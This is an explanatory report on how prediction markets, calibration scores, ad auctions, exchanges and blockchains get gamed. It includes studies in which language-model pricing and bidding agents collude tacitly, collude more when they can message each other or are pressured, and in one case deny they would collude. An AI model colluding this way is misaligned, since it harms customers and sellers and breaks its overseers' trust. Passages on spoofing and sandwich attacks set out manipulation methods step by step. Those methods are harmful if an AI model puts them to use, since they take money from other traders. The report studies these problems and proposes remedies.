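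Arbitrage removes contradictions between prices, so this kind of computing power makes the market's forecasts more consistent, but slower traders lose money as a result. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that accounts with more than 5,000 trades on Kalshi, a rival exchange, made up 0.2% of users but 78.7% of the volume in election markets. They were the only group to make a profit, at 1.5% of the amount they traded, while people who traded once lost 55.9%. Some of these heavy traders may not be bots. Of 12,355 Polymarket accounts that had bet on long shots, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) classed 760 as bots.

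### Traders who moved the result

Some Polymarket traders profited by changing the outcome instead of predicting it. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract on whether Bitcoin's price would rise over the next five minutes. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, then jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds before each contract closed. The price partly moved back within the next ten seconds, which suggests that the traders were pushing it rather than reacting to news.

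Dai and colleagues classed as manipulated the 10% of five-minute periods with the most unusual late trading. In normal periods, a side with a 90–100% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time. When a late push went against it in a manipulated period, it lost 34% of the time. The 821 accounts they identified as manipulators made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods over two months, and ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. They identified the accounts by their profits, so some may have been lucky, but as a group these accounts only broke even in the other periods.

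In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, soon taken over the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push now moves the result only a sixth as far. The same method identified 921 accounts that made $7.4 million in manipulated periods during the 79 days before the change. Over the next 79 days they made $8,000. The manipulators had needed money and good timing more than difficult calculations, and making the result more expensive to move was enough to stop them.

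Traders can also influence an outcome directly. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) analyses a market scoring rule with two traders whose own votes help decide the result. If the second trader is likely enough to trade, the first sets a price that lets them collude and share a profit, and the price no longer reflects the expected result.

### Calibration as a reward

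As the section on forecasters who know nothing showed, calibration is a weak pass/fail test. Paying forecasters for calibration causes a different problem, since even those who know the true probabilities can gain by hiding them.

A common measure, expected calibration error, works like the earlier calibration score but averages the gaps between forecasts and rain frequencies without squaring them. If 100 days all have different true chances of rain, spread evenly between one-third and two-thirds, an honest forecaster uses each figure once. The rain frequency for each forecast is then either 0% or 100%, and the average gap is about 0.48. Someone who says 50% every day has a gap of about 0.04. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), by Hartline, Hu and Wu, proves that for a broad family of measures, reporting the average chance every time, which requires only computing that average,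 does at least as well as honesty, whatever the outcomes.

Forecasters can also misreport later to offset earlier bad luck. Suppose it rained on 55 of the 100 days for which someone honestly forecast 50%. If they now say 50% on ten days that are certain to be dry, it will have rained on 55 of 110 days, which is perfect calibration. The ten false forecasts are useless for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024), by Haghtalab and colleagues, found large incentives to misreport under many existing measures. Under several of them, there are situations where a dishonest forecaster can reduce the expected total error to zero, while an honest forecaster's error grows with the square root of the number of forecasts.

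Measures based on how useful forecasts are for decisions have a related flaw. According to *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), they can reward forecasters for hedging against uncertainty that may come later.

Haghtalab and colleagues' measure checks calibration on a random subset of the days. The forecaster can't know which days will count, so adjusting later forecasts to cancel earlier errors is less useful, and the expected error from honest forecasting is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Hartline, Hu and Wu removed the remaining incentive to misreport when forecasts about independent events are made all at once. Their measure divides the forecasts into those above and below a threshold, squares the total error in each group, and averages the results over many thresholds. The expected square of a group's total error is the sum of the events'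 variances plus the square of any bias. Moving events between groups doesn't change the sum of the variances across both groups, so a forecaster can't gain by grouping them differently, and bias only adds to the error.

Lying is harder to prevent when forecasts are made one after another, because the forecaster sees earlier results before choosing the next report. For this case, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) constructs measures under which the most a forecaster can gain by lying, as a proportion of the error, shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows. None of these guarantees depends on a limit to the forecaster's computing power. A buyer can also avoid the problem by paying forecasters according to the Brier score and using calibration only as a diagnostic, as long as the forecasters don't compete on the published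 calibration figures.

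## Advertising auctions and bidding software

A search engine sells the same advertising positions thousands of times a day, so advertisers can see the result of one auction and change their bids before the next. Since the early 2000s, they have used software to do this faster than any person could. That software has exposed weaknesses in several sets of auction rules, usually using only simple calculations.

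### Overture's first-price auctions

Overture, which Yahoo bought in 2003, began auctioning search advertising in 1997. Advertisers bid a price per click for a keyword, higher bids got higher positions on the page, and everyone paid their own bid. *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) explains why the bids never settled. Suppose a click is worth 80 cents to one advertiser and 60 cents to another. Once the second bids 60 cents, the first takes the top position with 61. The second cannot profitably win it back, so they drop to the minimum bid of 5 cents, which still gets them the position below. The first then drops to 6 cents, and the two start outbidding each other again, a cent at a time.

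Overture's own software adjusted bids automatically. Advertisers entered the most they would pay, and the program raised their bid in one-cent steps to gain positions and lowered it when they would not lose a position. When two advertisers used the program, their bids rose slowly and dropped suddenly in a sawtooth pattern. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this pattern for most keywords most of the time in Overture's records of every bid in 1,000 leading keyword markets from June 2002 to June 2003.

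The cycles can reduce the seller's revenue. With a single position for sale, the price in the example would repeatedly climb from 5 to 60 cents, averaging 32.5 cents. Honest bids in a second-price auction would bring in 60 cents every time.

Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated Overture's actual loss by calculating what honest bidders would have paid under the VCG mechanism, described in the section on auctions for bundles. They assumed that each advertiser valued a click at its highest bid of the week. For keywords with at least ten bidders on average, VCG would have earned 7% more if every keyword brought in the same revenue, or 9% more if every keyword attracted the same number of searches and clicks. But across all keywords, it would have earned 24–34% less. Clicks may have been worth more than advertisers bid for them, so these figures probably understate VCG revenue, but they don't show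 that Overture would have gained overall. Edelman and Ostrovsky considered the keywords with more bidders the better guide because the number of bidders was growing.

An advertiser whose software was faster than everyone else's had a further advantage. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz give an example in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* with two positions and three advertisers, who value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The first advertiser's program reacts at once, while the others change their bids once a day. If the third bids $2 and the second $2.01, the program bids $2.02. The second advertiser gains nothing by bidding $3, because the program immediately bids $3.01 and the second then pays $3 for the same position. The search engine therefore earns at most $2.02 a click, however much the top position is worth to the two leading advertisers.

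### The generalized second-price auction

In February 2002, Google introduced a different rule, the generalized second-price auction, which Overture later adopted. Each advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser one position below, usually plus a cent, so advertisers no longer have to keep trimming their bids to avoid overpaying. With one position for sale, this is the ordinary second-price auction, but with several positions it is not truthful.

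Suppose the top position in the example gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 199. If everyone is honest, the first advertiser pays $4 a click and earns (10 − 4) × 200 = $1,200 an hour. If they bid $3 instead, they fall to second place and lose one click an hour, but they pay $2 a click and earn (10 − 2) × 199 = $1,592. The table omits the extra cent.

| Rule | Bids | First advertiser's hourly profit | Search engine's hourly revenue |
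|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized second-price | $10, $4, $2 | $1,200 | $1,198 |
| Generalized second-price | $3, $4, $2 | $1,592 | $998 |
| Generalized second-price | $10, $2.01, $2 | $1,598 | $800 |
| VCG | $10, $4, $2 | $1,598 | $800 |

The bids in the third row are an equilibrium, although the second advertiser bids about half of what a click is worth to them. Everyone pays exactly what they would pay under VCG. Edelman and colleagues prove that an equilibrium like this always exists, and that it brings the search engine the least revenue of any equilibrium in which no advertiser would rather swap bids with the one above. The table also suggests why search engines did not adopt VCG, since revenue would have fallen if advertisers had gone on bidding as before. VCG is also hard to explain to advertisers, and testing a new system costs money.

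Little stopped advertisers from exploiting the rule. The arithmetic is trivial, Yahoo displayed rivals' bids, and Google provided estimates that let advertisers work them out. In March and April 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the rankings for ten keywords about every seven minutes. On both Google and Yahoo, the median time before the top advertiser changed was 14 minutes. Such frequent changes would be surprising if bids simply reflected the value of a click. *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* also finds that price cycles can occur in second-price auctions.

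The search engines made it harder to run more elaborate schemes, in which programs would keep bids low and punish anyone who raised them. Advertisers could use only bidding software that the search engines had approved, and Yahoo limited how often a program could change a bid. Edelman and colleagues thought search engines were unlikely to approve software that colluded. Approval works as a safeguard only if the search engine can recognise collusion in a program's code or behaviour, which is harder when the program learns its strategy by itself.

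### Regret minimisation

Many advertisers now tell a learning agent what a click is worth to them and leave the bidding to it. Such agents are often designed to minimise regret. After a series of auctions, an agent's regret is

(total profit from the best single bid, chosen in hindsight) − (actual total profit).

Suppose an item is worth 10, and rivals bid 3, 7 and 4 in three first-price auctions. An agent that bids 5 each time wins twice and earns 10. Bidding just over 4 each time would have earned almost 12, so the agent's regret is about 2. An agent minimises regret if its average regret per auction approaches zero in the long run. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, cite studies of large advertising auctions in which bids were largely consistent with regret minimisation.

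Regret is calculated without accounting for how rivals would have reacted to a different bid, so agents can collude and still have no regret. In one of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, two agents in a first-price auction each value the item at 1. Their bids always match, and are at 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 for equal amounts of time. Each agent wins half the auctions and earns about 0.271 on average. No fixed bid would have earned more than 0.27, so neither agent has any regret, but the seller gets about 0.46 per item instead of nearly 1.

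### Lying to one's own agent

Kolumbus and Nisan studied what users should tell their bidding agents. Their main example is the multiplicative weights algorithm, which gives every possible bid a weight and chooses bids at random in proportion to those weights. After each auction, it increases the weights of the bids that would have earned the most.

Suppose two of these agents compete in repeated second-price auctions. One user has reported a value of 1 and the other 0.5. The first agent soon learns to bid above 0.5, because those bids always win. The second agent then loses no matter what it bids. All its bids earn zero, so its weights stop changing. It keeps bidding anywhere between 0 and 0.5, slightly more often near 0.5, and the winner pays an average of about 0.27 instead of 0.5.

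This gives users a reason to lie. A user who values the item at 0.4 would never win by reporting 0.4 against a rival's 0.5. If they report 1, their agent always wins and they gain about 0.13 per auction. A higher report works even better, because the rival's agent then wins fewer auctions early on and has less chance to learn that high bids are profitable. The item goes to the user who values it less, and the seller receives about 0.27, or two-thirds of the second-highest value.

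The lie requires no computation, since the user only has to type a larger number. But to profit from it, the user needs some idea of what the rival reported, because the average price is a little over half the rival's report. If the rival reported 0.9, the user with a value of 0.4 would win but lose money on average.

In a first-price auction, the same lie loses the user money. The winning agent pays its own bid, so it keeps trying lower ones. Whenever it bids too low, the rival's agent wins and learns to bid closer to its reported value. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if bids settle into a stable pattern, the agent with the higher report wins and pays roughly the other's report. This holds for all "mean-based" algorithms, which rarely choose bids that have done badly in the past. The user with a value of 0.4 would then win at about 0.5 and lose about 0.1 each time. The users in effect face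 a second-price auction, so their best strategy is to report their true values.

That result covers the sale of a single item. Kolumbus and Nisan also simulated an auction like Overture's, with two positions and two users who value clicks equally. When both users were honest, the search engine received 31% of the total value. In the equilibrium where both lied, one user exaggerated as much as possible, the other reported somewhat less than the true value, and the search engine received 11%. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) extends the analysis to other games and finds that a strategy that is always best for a person playing directly may not be the best one to tell an agent.

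Agent designers may be able to remove the incentive to lie in second-price auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan cite earlier work in which agents first bid at random for a long time. The weaker agent then wins often enough to learn that honest bids are best, and the usual second-price result holds again.

### Budgets and return targets

Advertisers may also give their software a budget or a target return. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) mentions Google's Smart Bidding, which tries to maximise the number or value of conversions, such as purchases. The proof that honest bidding is best in a second-price auction assumes that bidders care about profit and can treat each auction separately, but either assumption may fail for this kind of software.

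Suppose two ad slots are for sale, one after the other, and each is worth $6 to an advertiser. A rival values them at $12 each but has only $10 to spend. If the advertiser bids $6, the rival wins the first slot for $6 and has $4 left, so the advertiser gets the second for $4 and gains $2. If the advertiser instead bids $9.99 for the first slot, the rival pays $9.99 and has a cent left, so the advertiser gets the second for a cent and gains $5.99. The calculation is easy for anyone who knows the rival's budget, and a program could estimate that budget by watching when the rival stops bidding.

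A return target can make software bid more than an ad is worth. Suppose a program must win as much value as possible while getting at least $1 of value for every $1 it spends overall. Two ads are worth $10 each, and the highest rival bids are $4 and $14. Honest bids of $10 win only the first ad, but bids of $15 win both for $18, which still meets the target because the ads are worth $20 together.

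### Trial-and-error learners in first-price auctions

In 2019 Google switched its auctions for display advertising, the business at issue in the Project Bernanke allegations, from second-price to first-price. It also began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated both choices with two agents that use Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each agent keeps an estimate of the long-run value of every possible bid, usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. After each auction, it updates the estimate for the bid it made:

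new estimate = 0.95 × old estimate + 0.05 × (profit + 0.99 × highest estimate for any bid).

Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each. Two agents valued the item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The average price was 0.95 in second-price auctions and 0.24 in first-price auctions.

Suppose both agents bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One then tries 0.35, wins every auction and earns 0.65. The other starts losing and experiments until it also bids 0.35. Each now earns 0.325 on average, less than when both bid 0.30. Their estimates of what 0.30 earns still partly reflect those higher earnings, so they drift back down. This doesn't happen in a second-price auction, because winners cannot reduce the price by lowering their own bids.

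Several tests supported this explanation. Agents that started at 0.40 returned to honest bids in second-price auctions but kept bidding low in first-price ones. When the winner paid a mixture of the two bids, low bidding became more common as the winner's own bid made up more of the price. When Banchio and Skrzypacz made the agents experiment with lower bids, prices fell below the competitive level even in second-price auctions.

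Telling the agents the lowest winning bid, as Google does, almost eliminated the problem. They could then calculate what every bid would have earned and update all their estimates at once. After one agent moved to 0.35, the other could calculate that 0.30 would now lose, so its estimate of what 0.30 would earn fell quickly. Bids rose nearly to the competitive level.

Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that the same information might help more sophisticated agents collude, because an agent that remembers its rival's bids can punish the rival for raising them. They also found that, with three bidders, collusion was harder to sustain at the original discount factor of 0.99 but returned at 0.999, which gives future profits more weight.

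### Collusion or poor learning

These Q-learners keep no record of past auctions, so they cannot deliberately punish a rival. When both bid 0.25, each earns 0.375, and they miss the chance to earn 0.70 by bidding 0.30 while the other stays at 0.25. Critics argue that what looks like collusion between simple learners may be a failure to learn. Lee (2026) summarises the debate in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Abada and Lambin, and separately den Boer and colleagues, showed that too little experimentation can produce high prices. Asker and colleagues found that prices depend on whether an algorithm also learns from the choices it didn't make. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) ties the low revenue of first-price auctions to particular set-ups in which both bidders use the same kind of Q-learning.

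Too little experimentation cannot be the whole explanation. When Banchio and Skrzypacz let their agents experiment at a constant rate for 100 million auctions, bids in the first-price auction still stayed low most of the time. Calvano and colleagues, whose 2020 study of Q-learning sellers started much of this research, gave their agents a memory of past prices. According to Lee, those agents learned to punish price cuts and then return to high prices, as economists expect in deliberate collusion.

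Most better-designed learners do compete, however. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven learning algorithms in markets where two sellers offer identical products and the lower price takes every customer, which is a first-price auction in reverse. After ten million rounds, prices were competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, and in five of the seven with it. UCB favours options that might still turn out to be good, and two copies of it kept prices at 93% of the way from cost to the price ceiling.

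Algorithms that used the rival's price to calculate what each possible price would have earned became competitive within 10,000 rounds when paired with each other. Pairs that learned only from their own results took a median of 600,000 rounds, so better information usually reduces collusion among simple learners.

### Language models as sellers and bidders

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn how a market works. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms for 300 rounds. In the simplest version, each firm's costs were $1 a unit, the competitive price was about $1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged about $1.92. Each model received past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself notes for the next round. The models could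 communicate only through prices, and nobody told them to collude.

Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with each of two sets of instructions. Both told the model to maximise long-run profit. One also told it not to undermine profitability, and the other told it that lower prices usually sell more. Prices rose above the competitive level under both. Profits came close to those of a monopoly under the first set, and the average price was $1.69 under the second. Telling the models to prefer earlier profits left prices almost unchanged, although in theory it should make collusion harder.

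The models' notes suggested that they were trying to avoid starting a price war. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations, replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars and had it choose a price again. In 3,024 such trials, prices rose by an average of about 4 cents, or 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about the same amount. The models also tended to follow their rival's price up and down, which is consistent with rewarding high prices and punishing low ones.

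In a smaller experiment, two GPT-4 agents bid against each other in first-price auctions for an item they valued equally. Fish and colleagues ran 12 series of 300 auctions with each of two prompts. When told that lower bids mean higher profits, each bidder earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value, which leaves the seller about 77%. When told that higher bids win more often, each earned 0.6%, and the seller got almost everything. The bidders knew the lowest bid that would have won. The same information had made Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners compete, but it did not prevent GPT-4 from bidding low with the first prompt.

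### Whether stronger models collude more

This kind of collusion seems to require some ability. Fish and colleagues first tested five models without a competitor, and only GPT-4 found the monopoly price. But greater ability doesn't always lead to higher prices. In February 2026 they repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had brought GPT-4 close to monopoly profits. GPT-5.2 still colluded, but less successfully, with an average price of $1.79 and profits a little less than halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

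Results also vary between models of similar cost. Lee tested the cheapest models from four developers in markets with four sellers, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. The table shows what share of the possible gain from collusion each model achieved when all four sellers used it.

| Model | Share of the possible gain from collusion |
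|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

GPT-5 nano did not compete either. Its prices drifted above the monopoly level, where it lost too many customers, so an index based on profit alone would make its bad pricing look like competition.

Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion. Gemini usually started with the highest price, and mixed markets that included it were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. Gemini earned less than Claude and DeepSeek because they priced a few cents below it and it seldom responded to new undercutting once the market had settled. Two copies of GPT-5 nano among the four sellers were enough to keep any market from settling. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) similarly finds that when models differ in size, the larger one sets a high price and the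 smaller one follows.

How a firm uses a language model can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using language models to set prices in their market with identical products. When the models chose a price every round after reading the full price history, two of them could keep prices high. When they instead set probabilities for different prices every 25 rounds, based on a summary of results, they moved toward competitive prices. Under either arrangement, language models earned more than the slower learning algorithms they faced, by taking advantage of those algorithms' early experimentation. That advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that could work out what every price would have earned.

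Stronger models seem to bid more accurately. Shah, Zhu and Jiang (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, found that a reasoning model bid almost exactly as theory predicts in auctions where bidders have their own private values. Three large models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o, made larger errors, and most of those that erred in second-price auctions bid too little, whereas people tend to bid too much. In a second-price auction, bidding accurately means bidding honestly. But in repeated auctions against the same rivals, a bidder that reasons well may see that it earns more if everyone bids low.

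*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) reports that language-model sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other. Oversight reduced collusion, but sellers colluded sooner and more strongly when an authority figure pressured them to make more profit. Fish and colleagues excluded messages between agents, so their results may understate how much agents would collude in markets where they can communicate.

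Instructions alone are a weak safeguard against collusion. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead its users to collude with other sellers, its answer was no. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated their pricing experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested three remedies. Without a remedy, prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of markets under the instructions that favoured high prices and in 29% under the other instructions. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but did not eliminate overcharging. Deducting the expected cost of antitrust damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a random entrant that competed for customers pushed them below the benchmark for that market.

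## Financial exchanges and trading algorithms

Software also does most of the trading on stock and futures exchanges, where it competes in millionths of a second. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices, which traders use to judge supply and demand. Many contracts settle on a benchmark, such as an interest rate or a closing price, which an administrator calculates from recent trades or from figures that banks submit. Nobody can see whether a trader intends to honor an order or whether a bank believes the figure it submits. The order book and the benchmark are still good guides as long as each trader is too small to gain by distorting them, or too slow to withdraw a misleading order before someone accepts it. When this protection has failed, it has usually been because someone was faster, was better informed or had a larger share of the market,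 and seldom because they completed a hard calculation.

### Honesty in large markets

In 2019 Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish formalized the idea that small traders have little reason to lie. They call a mechanism strategy-proof in the large if, for any ε > 0, no participant can expect to gain more than ε by lying once there are enough participants. Each participant may know the distribution of the others' reports, but treats them as independent random draws and does not see them in advance.

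Suppose a seller offers many identical items at a single price, equal to the highest losing bid, and a buyer wants two. If the buyer's bid for the second item is the highest losing bid, bidding less for it would have lowered the price of the first. With ten rival bids spread evenly between $0 and $100, the chance of this is roughly one in ten and the saving averages about $9. With 10,000 rival bids, the chance is about one in 10,000 and the saving averages about a cent. An auction in which winners pay their own bids fails the test, because bidding low remains profitable however many rivals there are.

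The result does not require any limit on anyone's computing power. It can fail when a trader handles a large share of the volume, sees other people's orders before acting, or holds a side bet on the price. It can also fail when many traders run the same program, because their orders are no longer independent. The theory also assumes that all reports are simultaneous, whereas orders on most exchanges arrive one after another, and fast traders can exploit the sequence.

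### Orders placed to be cancelled

Suppose the best bid for a share is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.02, with 500 shares waiting on each side. The 500 shares on offer belong to a trader who wants to sell them quickly. The trader enters orders to buy 5,000 shares at $9.99, raising the buy side from 50% to 92% of the order book. Algorithms that compare the two sides to predict the next price move now forecast a rise and buy the trader's shares at $10.02. The trader then cancels the buy orders. These false orders carried little risk, because sellers would have filled the 500-share bid at $10.00 first.

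The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 defines spoofing by the trader's intent to cancel an order before anyone accepts it (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020). The arithmetic involved in spoofing is trivial, but a spoofer needs enough money to place large orders, a program fast enough to cancel them in time, and victims who learn from the order book.

*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) summarises the charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London. Prosecutors alleged that before the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when US shares briefly lost about a trillion dollars in value, Sarao's program placed some $200 million of orders that suggested the market would fall, and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. The US Department of Justice charged him with 22 criminal counts in 2015, and he pleaded guilty to two in 2016. The US futures regulator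 blamed him for much of the imbalance in orders on the day of the crash, although later research casts doubt on whether he caused it.

Such cases are hard to prove because honest traders also cancel most of their orders. Wang and colleagues cite a study of Nasdaq in which traders cancelled 95% of limit orders, half of them within a second.

To measure the harm from spoofing, researchers simulated a market with two types of trader. One type ignores the order book and bids at a random distance from its own estimate of the asset's value. The other uses recent orders to estimate the chance that an order at each possible price will trade, then picks the price with the highest expected profit. In most of the simulated markets without a spoofer, at least some traders did best by reading the order book. These traders generally brought prices closer to the asset's true value and raised the combined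 gains of all traders.

The spoofer kept a large false buy order one step below the best bid. Prices rose in every market tested, and rose more in the smaller ones. In a separate experiment, a manipulator bought a unit cheaply and sold it later, with or without spoofing in between. The table gives averages in the simulation's own units.

| | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Combined loss of traders who read the order book | 184 | 238 |
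| Combined gain of traders who ignore it | 19 | 40 |
| Manipulator's profit without spoofing | 201.8 | 46.3 |
| Manipulator's profit with spoofing | 206.1 | 50.5 |

Spoofing added only about 4 units to the manipulator's profit, far less than the misled traders lost. When Wang and colleagues let traders change strategy in response, fewer read the order book, but in most markets some still did. Reading it remained worthwhile despite the spoof orders, which kept spoofing worthwhile.

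Charging for cancellations would also penalise honest traders who need to update their prices. Wang and colleagues instead propose hiding the best few prices on each side of the order book. A spoofer then has to place false orders further from the current price, where they have less influence, and cannot easily tell how many genuine orders are ahead of them. Hiding one or two price levels generally left the order book useful to honest traders, but hiding four could lead many of them to ignore it. A spoofer could uncover the hidden prices by placing small test orders, but in the simulations the risk and effort outweighed the value of the information.

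Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in simulations that spoofing is much less profitable, and harms others less, when there are plenty of genuine orders. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) describes a simulation with 1,010 background traders, in which the victims were the ten fast traders that predicted prices from the order book. Larger false orders hurt them more, up to a limit.

A program may also learn to spoof without anyone intending it. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, model an algorithm that places orders on both sides of the order book although it wants to trade on only one. No single order is manipulative, and manipulation arises only from a particular sequence of actions. From this model, they conclude that conditions on Nasdaq favour such learning. They don't identify any real algorithm that manipulates the market, but their conclusion exposes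 a weakness in a law that depends on intent.

### Moving a benchmark

LIBOR, an interest rate used in contracts worth trillions of dollars until 2023, depended on what banks said it would cost them to borrow. The administrator dropped the highest and lowest quarter of the submissions and averaged the rest. With 16 banks, eight submissions counted, so a bank in the middle that raised its figure by 0.02 percentage points could raise the average by 0.0025 points. On a $10 billion contract for three months, that increase is worth $62,500. In 2012 Barclays paid about $450 million to settle findings by US and British authorities that its staff had submitted false figures, often to suit its own traders.

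The rates that replaced LIBOR rely mostly on actual trades, so a bank can no longer simply report a figure that suits it. But traders can still move such benchmarks by trading. The contracts that settle on a benchmark often cover far more of an asset than the trades that determine it (Zhang 2019). Suppose a trader holds contracts on a million barrels of oil, and buying 20,000 barrels at the right moment raises the benchmark by 10 cents a barrel. The trader gains $100,000 on the contracts and, even after overpaying by 50 cents a barrel, loses only $10,000 on the purchases.

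Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated traders who manipulated a benchmark to profit from contracts tied to it. Some followed simple rules, and others used deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error. The manipulators earned less from trading but gained much more from the benchmark contracts. Traders in the market were better off as a group when both sources of profit were counted. Investors on the other side of the benchmark contracts lost money, and they might not have traded in the underlying market.

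The Polymarket traders who pushed the price of Bitcoin just before their contracts closed used the same method. In each case the manipulator needs a large position and enough money to move a thin market. Trial and error can help traders find the cheapest moment to push the price, but they can manipulate the mechanism even if they cannot find that moment.

### Races for stale prices

An honest order can become misleading before its owner can withdraw it. Suppose a trading firm offers 1,000 shares at $10.02, and news arrives that makes them worth $10.05. The firm tries to cancel, while nine rivals each try to buy all the shares at the old price for a $30 profit. If all ten are equally fast and the exchange handles messages one at a time, the firm loses the race 90% of the time. It therefore has to charge everyone slightly more for trading to cover its losses from outdated prices.

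Firms competing to trade on news all understand it and can do the calculation, so their only advantage is speed. They have built microwave links between cities, rented space next to exchanges' computers and moved their algorithms from software into specialised chips.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured how often such races occur. Ordinary market data include only the orders that changed the order book, so the losers are invisible. They obtained every message sent to or from the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies' shares during nine weeks in autumn 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. For shares in the 100 largest companies, they found that:

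- Each company's shares had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute.
- The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second.
- Races accounted for 22% of trading volume.
- The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races turned out to be unprofitable one second later.

Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the buying and selling at stale prices but had posted only 42% of those prices, so on balance they took money from slower firms. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange after the first losing one and won only because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

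Profits from the races equal 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value of all trading outside them. Investors paid just over 3 basis points to trade, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would cut this cost by 17%. Extrapolating to the world's stock markets, they estimate that around $5 billion a year is at stake. The worldwide figure is rough because the measurements come from one exchange in 2015 and speeds have since increased.

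Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then execute them all at a single price. If the news arrives early in that period, the firm in the example has plenty of time to cancel. If it arrives too late to cancel, the nine rivals must compete on price instead of speed, and their bids push the price towards $10.05. A firm with a lead of 10 millionths of a second benefits only when the news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second of the period, which is 0.01% of the time.

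A single price for each batch also brings the exchange closer to Azevedo and Budish's large market, in which all orders count as simultaneous. But if traders can see the orders in a batch as they arrive, a spoofer can still place misleading ones and cancel them before the auction. Batch auctions have also struggled to replace continuous trading. Taiwan's stock exchange switched to continuous trading in 2020 after years of using batch auctions.

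### Reordering transactions on blockchains

On many blockchains, traders' orders are public before anyone carries them out. They wait in a shared queue until a block producer, a participant whose turn it is to add to the record, chooses which to include and in what order. In 2020, Phil Daian and colleagues showed that bots on Ethereum, the largest blockchain for such trading, were watching this queue and bidding up fees to get their own transactions ahead of other people's. The profit available from choosing the order is now usually called maximal extractable value, or MEV. Daian and colleagues called it "miner extractable value", after the miners who then produced the blocks.

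The simplest way to make such a profit at another trader's expense is a sandwich. Many blockchain exchanges have no order book and trade from a pool of two assets, keeping the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000,000, and a customer sends an order to spend $50,000 on tokens. Ignoring fees, the customer would receive 1,000 − 1,000,000,000/1,050,000 = 47.6 tokens. A bot that sees the order acts in three steps:

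1. It pays for a place ahead of the customer and spends $50,000 itself, receiving the 47.6 tokens.
2. The customer's order goes through at the higher price and brings in only 43.3 tokens.
3. The bot immediately sells its 47.6 tokens for about $54,750, a profit of $4,750.

Customers can protect themselves by stating the fewest tokens they will accept, but stating their true minimum is safe only if nobody can read it and act first. A bot that reads it can work out how much to take. A customer who honestly states a minimum of 45 tokens will probably get little more than 45. One who states 47.5 loses almost nothing to the bot but risks having the order fail if the price moves for other reasons.

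The bot can easily calculate its trade once it has seen the order. Finding the most profitable arrangement of all the transactions in a block is much harder, and specialised firms now compete to do it. Flashbots, a research company that studies and organises this trade, counted about $675 million in such profits on Ethereum between January 2020 and September 2022. That figure covers only the types of transaction its software could recognise. It also includes arbitrage between exchanges, which brings their prices closer together and doesn't necessarily harm other traders.

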